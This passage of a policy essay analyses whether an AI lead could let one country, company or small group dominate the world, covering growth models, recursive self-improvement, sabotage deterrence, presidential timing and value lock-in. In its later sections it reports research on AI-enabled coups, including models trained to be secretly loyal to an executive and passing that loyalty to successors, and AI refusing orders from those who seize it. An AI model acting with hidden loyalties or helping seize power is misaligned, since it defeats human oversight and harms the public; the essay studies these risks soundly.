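Even in the last column, the rival stays 2.5 years behind the leader. It takes that long to reach size 1, where the leader began, and then follows the same path. The ratio rises because the leader grows by a larger and larger factor every 2.5 years. The equation makes the leader infinitely large after 10 years, so it can only describe the period before shortages of energy, materials or ideas slow growth. The rival would then reach the same limits a little later, unless the leader used that time to stop it.

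A head start matters more when economies grow faster. A country seven months ahead of a rival would have about 1% more output if economies double every 30 years, as they roughly have in recent history. It would have about 50% more if they double every year, and 128 times as much if they double every month.

### Trade and copying

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson uses the equation for accelerating growth to ask whether a country could dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He thinks growth could speed up after AGI because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

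The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc with three times its output, and by the same equation they would pull ahead. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (He presumably applies the eightfold rise to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

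No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many places, and a leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that make chips. Davidson imagines such a break in trade cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's total, and if output then doubled every year or faster, the leader could soon make up the loss. It might also threaten to stop trading to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

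The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that copying an invention is easier than making it. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technology. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce.

AGI could also spread technology to other countries through ordinary business. American AI might do the cognitive work, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. In Davidson's example, AI systems from American companies instruct workers in German factories on how to build better robots, which can then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that are very profitable for American companies.

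Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to outgrow other countries.

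A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay replied that secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because there will be no human researchers to leak or spy. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good point about research secrets, but it applies less to products, because buyers can take apart a robot, and rivals can train their own models on the answers of an AI that a company sells access to.

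An economic lead could still be temporary, because others would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would make its lead permanent.

The winning bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. If it did, the values that lasted would be the ones its members shared.

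### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The head start matters most if AI improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this feedback loop would accelerate progress without more researchers or chips. The condition depends on how much faster algorithms improve once they are already 1% better. If they improve less than 1% faster, percentage growth slows. If they improve exactly 1% faster, it stays steady, and if they improve more than 1% faster, it accelerates. In the equations above, this number is the power of x, which is ½, 1 or 2.

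Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on two effects. Better algorithms usually make the next improvement harder to find, but they also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. To estimate the combined effect, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency multiplies by 2.7. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must therefore make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

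Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably even further below the threshold, but they also think it has been rising.

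The comparison depends heavily on rough inputs. One cited estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold in the same formula to about 7%, below the estimated gain. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI research has not begun to accelerate itself, and even weaker evidence about whether it will next year.

Even if AI research did start to accelerate itself, the process could stall. If AI repeatedly halves the cost of one part of training but can't improve another necessary part, the second part soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and further gains in the first hardly matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that shortages of computing power, energy or time for experiments may limit the process. AI might also get much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, without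 improving much at running an economy or an army.

The acceleration might not belong to one country, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements that organisations share can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation's research is. A country that stopped sharing to protect its lead might lose the acceleration that made the lead valuable.

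### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a seven-month lead makes them about 1.9 times as efficient. That is a real advantage, but it would do little to let the leading country decide for the rest unless progress became much faster.

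The lag between public American and Chinese models could differ from the lag that matters for power, because companies in either country might keep their best systems for internal use. The delay between an American release and a comparable open-weight model can also mislead about the national gap. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight while the best American ones are not, so the delay partly reflects which companies choose to publish their parameters.

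Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has fewer chips. A country with a fifth of the chips could run about a fifth as many copies of a stolen AI model that does research, and those copies would have less computing power for experiments. American chip controls could therefore preserve some of the US lead after a theft. The advantage of having more chips would be larger if, as Cunningham and colleagues report, algorithmic progress has so far helped the largest training runs most.

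Theft remains a serious threat to the lead in algorithms. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". If China could keep stealing parameters well into the takeoff, the United States would not stay months ahead in software for long. But China might not try hard enough in time. Delaney thinks influential people there are less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

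### From better AI to power over other countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with AI scientists far better than any human could keep inventing new weapons before its rivals could counter the last one, and that a good enough missile defence might make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless.

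Nuclear weapons are also the best reason to doubt that the first country to superintelligence could decide for the rest. Delaney points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems out of hackers' reach by keeping them off every network. An attacker could try to disable the missiles in another way, such as with swarms of tiny drones, but would probably miss some. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to destroy many cities. A nuclear-armed government could therefore refuse a demand to change its political system even if its economy were tiny by comparison, at least until the leading country had built a defence it trusted to protect its own cities.

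In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, rather than at a single moment. Scientific discoveries need testing, and factories need time to turn designs into goods, so no country would have an overwhelming advantage in everything at once. This forecast is as much about the pace of AI progress as about war. If Mazarr is right, the leader's advantage over its rivals stays modest, but if progress accelerates sharply, all those steps could take only a few months.

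A country with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't conquer the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that states seldom risk all their territory for a chance to gain a little more, but that an AI need not be as cautious. Delaney adds that a country with a large enough advantage to guarantee victory might still suffer heavy losses. The leading country might prefer to trade with China, or to avoid even a small risk to its own cities. Other countries could then keep their own values because the leading country let them.

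### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might first hack a training run and, if that failed, bomb data centres. Countries that expected this would have less reason to race.

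Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage are realistic because the best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. They would reserve severe sabotage for particularly dangerous steps, above all using many AI systems to design the next generation without people. They say most projections put months or years between that step and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

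Critics have attacked almost every part of this plan. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country loses as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still help against a country determined to continue, because that country would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres.

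Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. But sabotage that delayed only the few sites training the leading model might be enough. His worry about timing is harder to answer. A country that finished its superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack, so its rivals would feel pressure to strike early, on poor information.

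The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is that a rival's progress is hard to see. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal fails to meet established conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can work too. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

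Better security could make sabotage more dangerous without ending it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if hacking and covert operations stop working, the threat of sabotage would depend on missiles alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, still want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, as part of a plan to avoid disaster whichever way the technology develops. Mazarr would add mutual promises not to attack. Stronger defences would reassure a country that feared attack, but would also protect one trying to dominate the others.

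Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage would stop an American bid in this way. Even if the United States refused to back down, a six-month delay would erase most of a seven-month lead.

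### When a company holds the system

Much of this debate treats each country as a single actor. Delaney says that this fits China fairly well but that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. The first American superintelligence could belong to a company whose aims differ from the government's.

Davidson considers whether such a company could outgrow the world by itself. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would also need factories and machines, of which the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company acquired $1 trillion worth, had nine months before a competitor caught up, and could double its machines every month, it would end up with $512 trillion worth. If they doubled only once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period soon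 after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion worth. He thinks a company is less likely to succeed than a country but finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". He later raised his estimate of its chances because AI might be well beyond AGI by the time the attempt began.

The company's own government would have strong reasons to stop it. The gentlest method is a contract, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the limits of contracts. The government could exclude Claude from defence work, but that didn't give it a version of Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

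American law offers stronger methods. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, though it is unclear whether he could use it to make a company retrain a model. Seizing the company would probably need a new law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

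China's government would face fewer legal obstacles to taking over an AI company. The Communist Party has organisations inside many private companies, a 2017 law requires companies to support state intelligence work, and no independent court could stop a takeover that the leadership wanted. The government would still have to notice in time that a company had built a system worth taking over.

Courts might also be too slow to settle who controls a superintelligence. The appeals court in Washington took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, and an entire takeoff might last no longer. While waiting for a ruling, a company could use its AI to lobby officials and make the government dependent on its services.

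Soldiers could quickly occupy a data centre, but to control the AI inside they would need its parameters, its passwords and people who knew how to run it. Even then, the AI might not obey them, because the company might have trained it to take orders only from certain executives or to refuse certain tasks no matter who asked. A government that waited until an AI was obviously decisive would inherit values the company had already chosen, and would need the company's engineers, or the AI itself, to change them.

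## Why it could matter which president is in office

American directives on AI and ideology have so far depended on the president. Trump scrapped Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists this among his achievements. The next president could scrap Trump's policies just as quickly.

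These reversals are disruptive, but they also correct mistakes. Suppose a rule meant to keep dogma out of federal chatbots makes them evasive about the history of segregation. Teachers complain, newspapers report it, and a later president withdraws the rule.

According to the timing argument, if an AI system gained decisive power in 2028 and its values never changed again, no later election could remove what the 2028 administration had put into it. Republicans have as much reason to worry about this as Democrats, because the same event in 2024 would have preserved Biden's equity policy.

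In September 2026 Trump said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to him. If he is right, much depends on who is president when AI needs to be controlled.

### Political dates and AI forecasts

Vought's memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. Trump will still be in office then, so his administration will choose whether to renew it. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time, but a Republican successor might keep his directives.

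Some of the earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he gives this a 50% chance of happening, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

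In November the group considered a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI will probably reach this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

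Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. It moved three years largely because of this one report, so it could move back after the next.

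Others are more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

Since October 2025, OpenAI has publicly aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its staff may privately expect one earlier or later. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

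None of these forecasts dates superintelligence directly. Lifland and Kokotajlo come closest in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares real progress with their scenario, where AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

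By July, progress looked closer to 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the takeoff would end around the end of 2028. This small revision would move superintelligence from the next president's first year to Trump's last weeks in office.

| Date | Political event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A new Congress meets in January, and the budget office's memorandum expires on 11 December unless renewed | Superhuman AI researcher likely (Lifland and colleagues) |
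| March 2028 | Presidential primaries | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| Mid-2028 | Party conventions | Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder |
| Around the end of 2028 | Election on 7 November, inauguration on 20 January | *AI 2027* takeoff ends, at 75% of the scenario's pace |
| Mid-2029 | New president's first year | The same takeoff ends, at 65% of the pace |
| 2050 | Six presidential elections will have taken place since 2026 | Experts' median for AGI |

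OpenAI's chief global affairs officer expects AI to be the top issue in the next presidential election (Lehane, *2028*, 2026). If the earliest forecasts are right, the decisive AI system might exist before the winner of that election takes office.

### A worked example with invented numbers

For a president's directive to become permanent, the decisive system would have to arrive during that president's term, the directive would have to materially shape the system's values, and those values would then have to be locked in. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the chances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier events have happened.

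0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%

| What has to happen | Invented chance | Result if the chance is 0.1 higher | Result if it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system arrives during the term | 0.3 | 4% | 10% |
| The directive shapes the system | 0.2 | 4.5% | 15% |
| Lock-in follows | 0.5 | 3.6% | 6% |

Doubling any of the three chances doubles the result. But adding a given number of percentage points to the chance of the directive having influence increases the result more than adding them to either of the others, because that chance starts lowest.

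Forecasters disagree most openly about the arrival date. Someone who trusts the survey of experts might put the chance of arrival by January 2029 at 2%, which would lower the result to 0.2%, while someone who trusts the AI Futures Project might put it at 60%, which would raise the result to 6%.

The calculation also leaves out what the other candidate would have done. If both candidates would have issued the same directive, the election result makes no difference to that directive. If there is an 80% chance that the rival would have chosen differently, the chance that the election decides which directive becomes permanent is 2.4%.

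### Whether a president's policy would reach the system

An estimate of 0.2 is probably too high for the current directives. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the budget office's guidance reads more like the terms for a high-risk contract than like the order it carries out. The word "woke" appears in the guidance only as part of the order's title. There also appears to be no causal evidence that the directives have changed any model's politics.

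A president could influence a laboratory more directly, for example by using emergency powers, threatening to label it a supply chain risk or placing officials inside it. If the chance of shaping the system by any means were 0.4, the result in the example would be 6%. The timing argument is therefore a stronger reason to care about who is president than about the text of an executive order.

Developers' choices also change more slowly than federal policy. Anthropic says its effort to stop Claude from taking sides began under Biden and continued under Trump. A model finished in February 2029 would be shaped much more by the previous four years than by the new president's first month. A new president might even take office after a system's training had ended, too late to influence it. But a company's owner can act faster than any government, as Musk's changes to Grok showed.

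Congress could also limit what a president does. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats can investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies without the president's consent. But to pass a law over a presidential veto, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

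Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for regulating the most advanced models. The bills it covers are mainly about safety, jobs, security and data centres, and none is presented as a rule on models' political values. The FRONTIER Act, one of these bills, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover systems that the procurement rules miss. Because the secretary serves the president, the act would also make it matter more who is president.

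Congress and the courts both move slowly compared with AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre in the several years it can take Congress to act. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's ban took months to produce two conflicting rulings. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, but a state would struggle to overrule the president on a system that the federal government treated as a national security matter.

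### The order on "super intelligence"

White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and similar documents. This is a change of terminology, though the title might suggest that the order deals with these questions. According to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, whatever its level of ability, so it would include a program that sorts post.

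The order doesn't address values or set a standard of truth or neutrality, and it leaves earlier presidential actions and contracts unchanged. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" based on the technology's capabilities. If Congress adopted a definition, it would affect which systems other laws covered, but the order doesn't require the proposed definition to include a system's goals or who may set them.

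The administration announced a voluntary accord with six technology companies on the same day. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the controls cover subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and doesn't mention political bias.

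A second order signed that day may have more effect on the answers Americans get from a model. It creates America.gov, where people will be able to ask questions about federal services in plain language, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. The General Services Administration will run the site, and the neutrality principles will apply to any language model it buys for it. Even if America.gov were badly slanted, a later president could correct it by changing the model or its instructions.

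### China's less predictable calendar

China has no scheduled change of government that could reverse its AI rules. Successive sets of rules since 2021 have included a requirement to promote or uphold core socialist values. The wording of the doctrine would be much the same whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2030.

The interpretation of the doctrine could change much more, especially during the succession to Xi Jinping. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, so no law fixes a date for him to leave. The Party's next national congress, due in 2027, could reappoint him. A lock-in before he left would preserve his reading of the twelve values, or his power to keep changing it. If the lock-in came during a struggle to succeed him, it could favour whichever faction controlled the laboratory, even one that would have lost without AI.

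Correction also takes longer in a system like China's. Mao ruled for 27 years, and the Party condemned the Cultural Revolution only after his death. American voters can reject a president's directives at an election within four years. A lock-in would therefore remove a regular means of correction in the United States and, in China, a slow and unpredictable one that has still mattered a great deal.

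### Remedies for bad timing

Putting the rules into a statute would stop a new president from reversing them on the first day. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, so it is a poor way to prescribe a model's political views. A statute would be better used to limit presidential power, for example by barring any president from secretly ordering a laboratory to make a system loyal to one person. Such a law would protect both parties without requiring them to agree on what neutrality means.

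Sunset clauses force officials to reconsider a rule, but the one in Vought's memorandum is weak because the budget director can override it. If a rule expired a few months after an inauguration, the new administration would decide whether to renew it. Even after the rule expired, someone would still have to retrain or replace any model trained under it.

Rules against irreversible commitments would deal with lock-in more directly. A government could ban AI systems whose goals a later elected government couldn't change, or require Congress's approval before AI took over army or police jobs that now depend on human loyalty. It could also require developers to be able to shut their systems down, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would. These rules would have to take effect before anyone had a decisive system, because a president who already controlled one might ignore them.

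Delay would give Congress more time to pass such laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He didn't propose waiting for a different president. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

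Even a short delay could change which president is in office when superintelligence arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is equally likely to arrive on any day from the start of 2028 to the end of 2031. The chance of it arriving before the inauguration on 20 January 2029 is about 26%. A 90-day delay would lower that to 20%, and a one-year delay to about 1%. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to each of four generations of models, the total could approach a year, though companies would presumably find other useful work to do while they waited.

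Nobody can know that the later president would choose better values, so delay isn't a reliable way to get them. A party that expected to lose in 2028 would have a reason to resist a delay into 2029, while its opponents would have a reason to support it. Any delay would be easier to defend if Congress tied it to safety tests instead of a date.

The proposals for longer delays differ in who would have to agree. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development in the United States until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That objection would be weaker if China slowed down too.

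The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a delay of that kind, in which both governments act to push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. Americans would elect a president two more times before it arrived, in 2032 and 2036. In the scenario, AI research also becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so the president in 2040 would be much less likely to control the only decisive system.

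## Whether one country's values would be worse to entrench than another's

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That reason holds only if it would be worse for such a state to entrench its rule than for the United States or its allies to entrench theirs. Many Americans would find this too obvious to argue about. Chinese officials start instead from the worry that one country might choose a political system for all the others.

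### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require American values to be correct. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the country that led on it power over the rest.
2. A dictator with that power could make his rule permanent.
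3. Since nobody knows which values are right, people need to keep the means of correcting their mistakes.
4. Democracies have those means, and would keep them after winning.

The first premise, that a lead brings control, is doubtful for the reasons already given. The second rests partly on the point that loyal AI could replace a ruler's soldiers and police. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the people who now carry out an autocrat's orders often refuse to be as cruel as he would like. Aschenbrenner adds that AI systems could check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection.

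The third premise is attractive because people who disagree about almost everything else can accept it. A socialist and a libertarian each have reason to want another chance if the other wins.

Aschenbrenner hardly defends the fourth premise. He thinks anyone with superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He says he dearly hopes Americans will rely on the wisdom of their constitution's framers instead, but that hope is not enough to support an argument for winning the race.

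Aschenbrenner also differs from Amodei on how to treat the losing side. Once China had clearly lost, he would have the United States promise not to interfere in its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for limits on weapons and rules on safety. The Communist Party would presumably stay in power, so an American victory would give China's 1.4 billion people no new way to correct their government.

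Amodei was more ambitious in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off giving up the contest. In his 2026 policy essay, he proposed that members keep full authority over their own affairs but reject AI-powered repression, and that the coalition try to bring in the whole world. He went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggesting that autocracy may become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the Industrial Revolution.

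Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might abuse AI to seize power, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance. AI tools need very few operators, so a democratic government could use them to get around safeguards that now depend on many soldiers and officials. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, even for a democracy facing a hostile autocracy.

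That doesn't satisfy Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, which accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It objects that the military he wants to strengthen answers to a president who has just invaded another country. The language is harsh, but Amodei's argument does have a gap, because elections make a president answer to his own voters and people in other countries can't vote him out.

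### The Chinese government's case

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, the Chinese government claims that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes forming exclusive groups on ideological lines to hold other countries back, and using "technological monopolies" to break supply chains. It also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system, and wants AI to stay under human control.

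In July 2025, the Chinese government followed this with a global action plan that treats AI mainly as a means of development and promises to help poorer countries with infrastructure and training. Presenting the plan in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Applied to lock-in, the position would be that no country has the right to choose another's political system, that most of the world's people need growth more than instruction in government, and that a monopoly on superintelligence would leave them dependent on its owner. The outcome to fear most would therefore be a decisive lead for one country, especially one that has announced plans to change the others.

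American writing offers some support for that fear. Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that his September 2026 essay limits any slowdown to the size of the American lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance.

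The worry extends beyond Beijing. Writing for an Indian newspaper, Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that if the two powers dominate the most advanced AI, other countries could have little influence over the rules that govern it.

A major weakness of the principle of non-interference, though, is that it protects a country's government from foreigners but does nothing to protect people from their own government. When Beijing claims a right to China's own path, it assumes that the Party is entitled to choose that path, and a journalist in a Chinese prison has no say in it. Even if China won the race and kept every promise in the initiative, the Party could still make its rule at home permanent.

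The promises are also easy to make now, because a country that trails in AI loses nothing by opposing monopolies. It might change its position once it had one. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, and his own promise of non-interference is just as untested.

Some Chinese philosophers make a case that doesn't depend on trusting the Party. Bai Tongdong of Fudan University argues in *Against Political Equality* (2019) that one person, one vote gives too little weight to people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations. His proposed system, which is very different from China's present one, would pair an elected chamber with one chosen for ability and virtue, and would keep free speech and the rule of law.

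Bai's objection becomes much stronger when applied to superintelligence, which he wasn't writing about. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, less than 2% of the world's population. If the winner could permanently set the world's politics, nearly everyone affected would be a foreigner or not yet born. The objection is even stronger against the Party, whose Central Committee has about 200 full members. An electorate of 155 million is far harder to capture or silence than a committee.

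Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disagrees with the official position in a different way. He has revived the old idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", to describe a political order that treats nobody as an outsider. In his view, the basic unit of politics is the whole world, which is hard to reconcile with a governance initiative built on state sovereignty. Neither Zhao nor the initiative explains who would control the AI.

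### Who inside the country would hold the system

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or a single person, seize power even in an established democracy. In the past, coup plotters have needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate or at least stand aside, but AI could do those people's jobs. Both governments' supporters tend to treat a country as one actor, which leaves out this possibility.

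Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three conditions that would make this more likely. One is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might order the army to replace soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, and nobody in the chain of command could then refuse an illegal order.

An executive at an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him while appearing to obey the law. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on this loyalty, and a government that bought the later models for its army would be giving the executive military power.

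The last condition is exclusive access. For months, a project's leaders might be the only people with access to an AI that could plan strategy, hack computers and design weapons better than anyone outside the project. They could use it to find weak points in a constitution or to outmanoeuvre a legislature that was still using an older model.

If the argument is right, a data centre's being American is poor evidence about who will benefit. But the country still affects how easily these conditions arise. China's armed forces already answer to the Party, so building military AI to obey the Party's leadership would follow existing practice. American officers swear to support the Constitution, and a president who wanted an army loyal to himself would have to break with that practice in view of courts, Congress and the press. They might not stop him, but they would have a chance to, which nobody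 in Beijing has.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other things, that developers look for hidden loyalties, avoid giving one small group sole use of the most powerful systems, and train AI to refuse to help with coups. The last recommendation has become legally awkward in the United States because the appeals court in Washington treated Claude's trained refusals as manipulation. The Pentagon could try to apply the same reasoning to a model trained to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power.

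### The case against the contest

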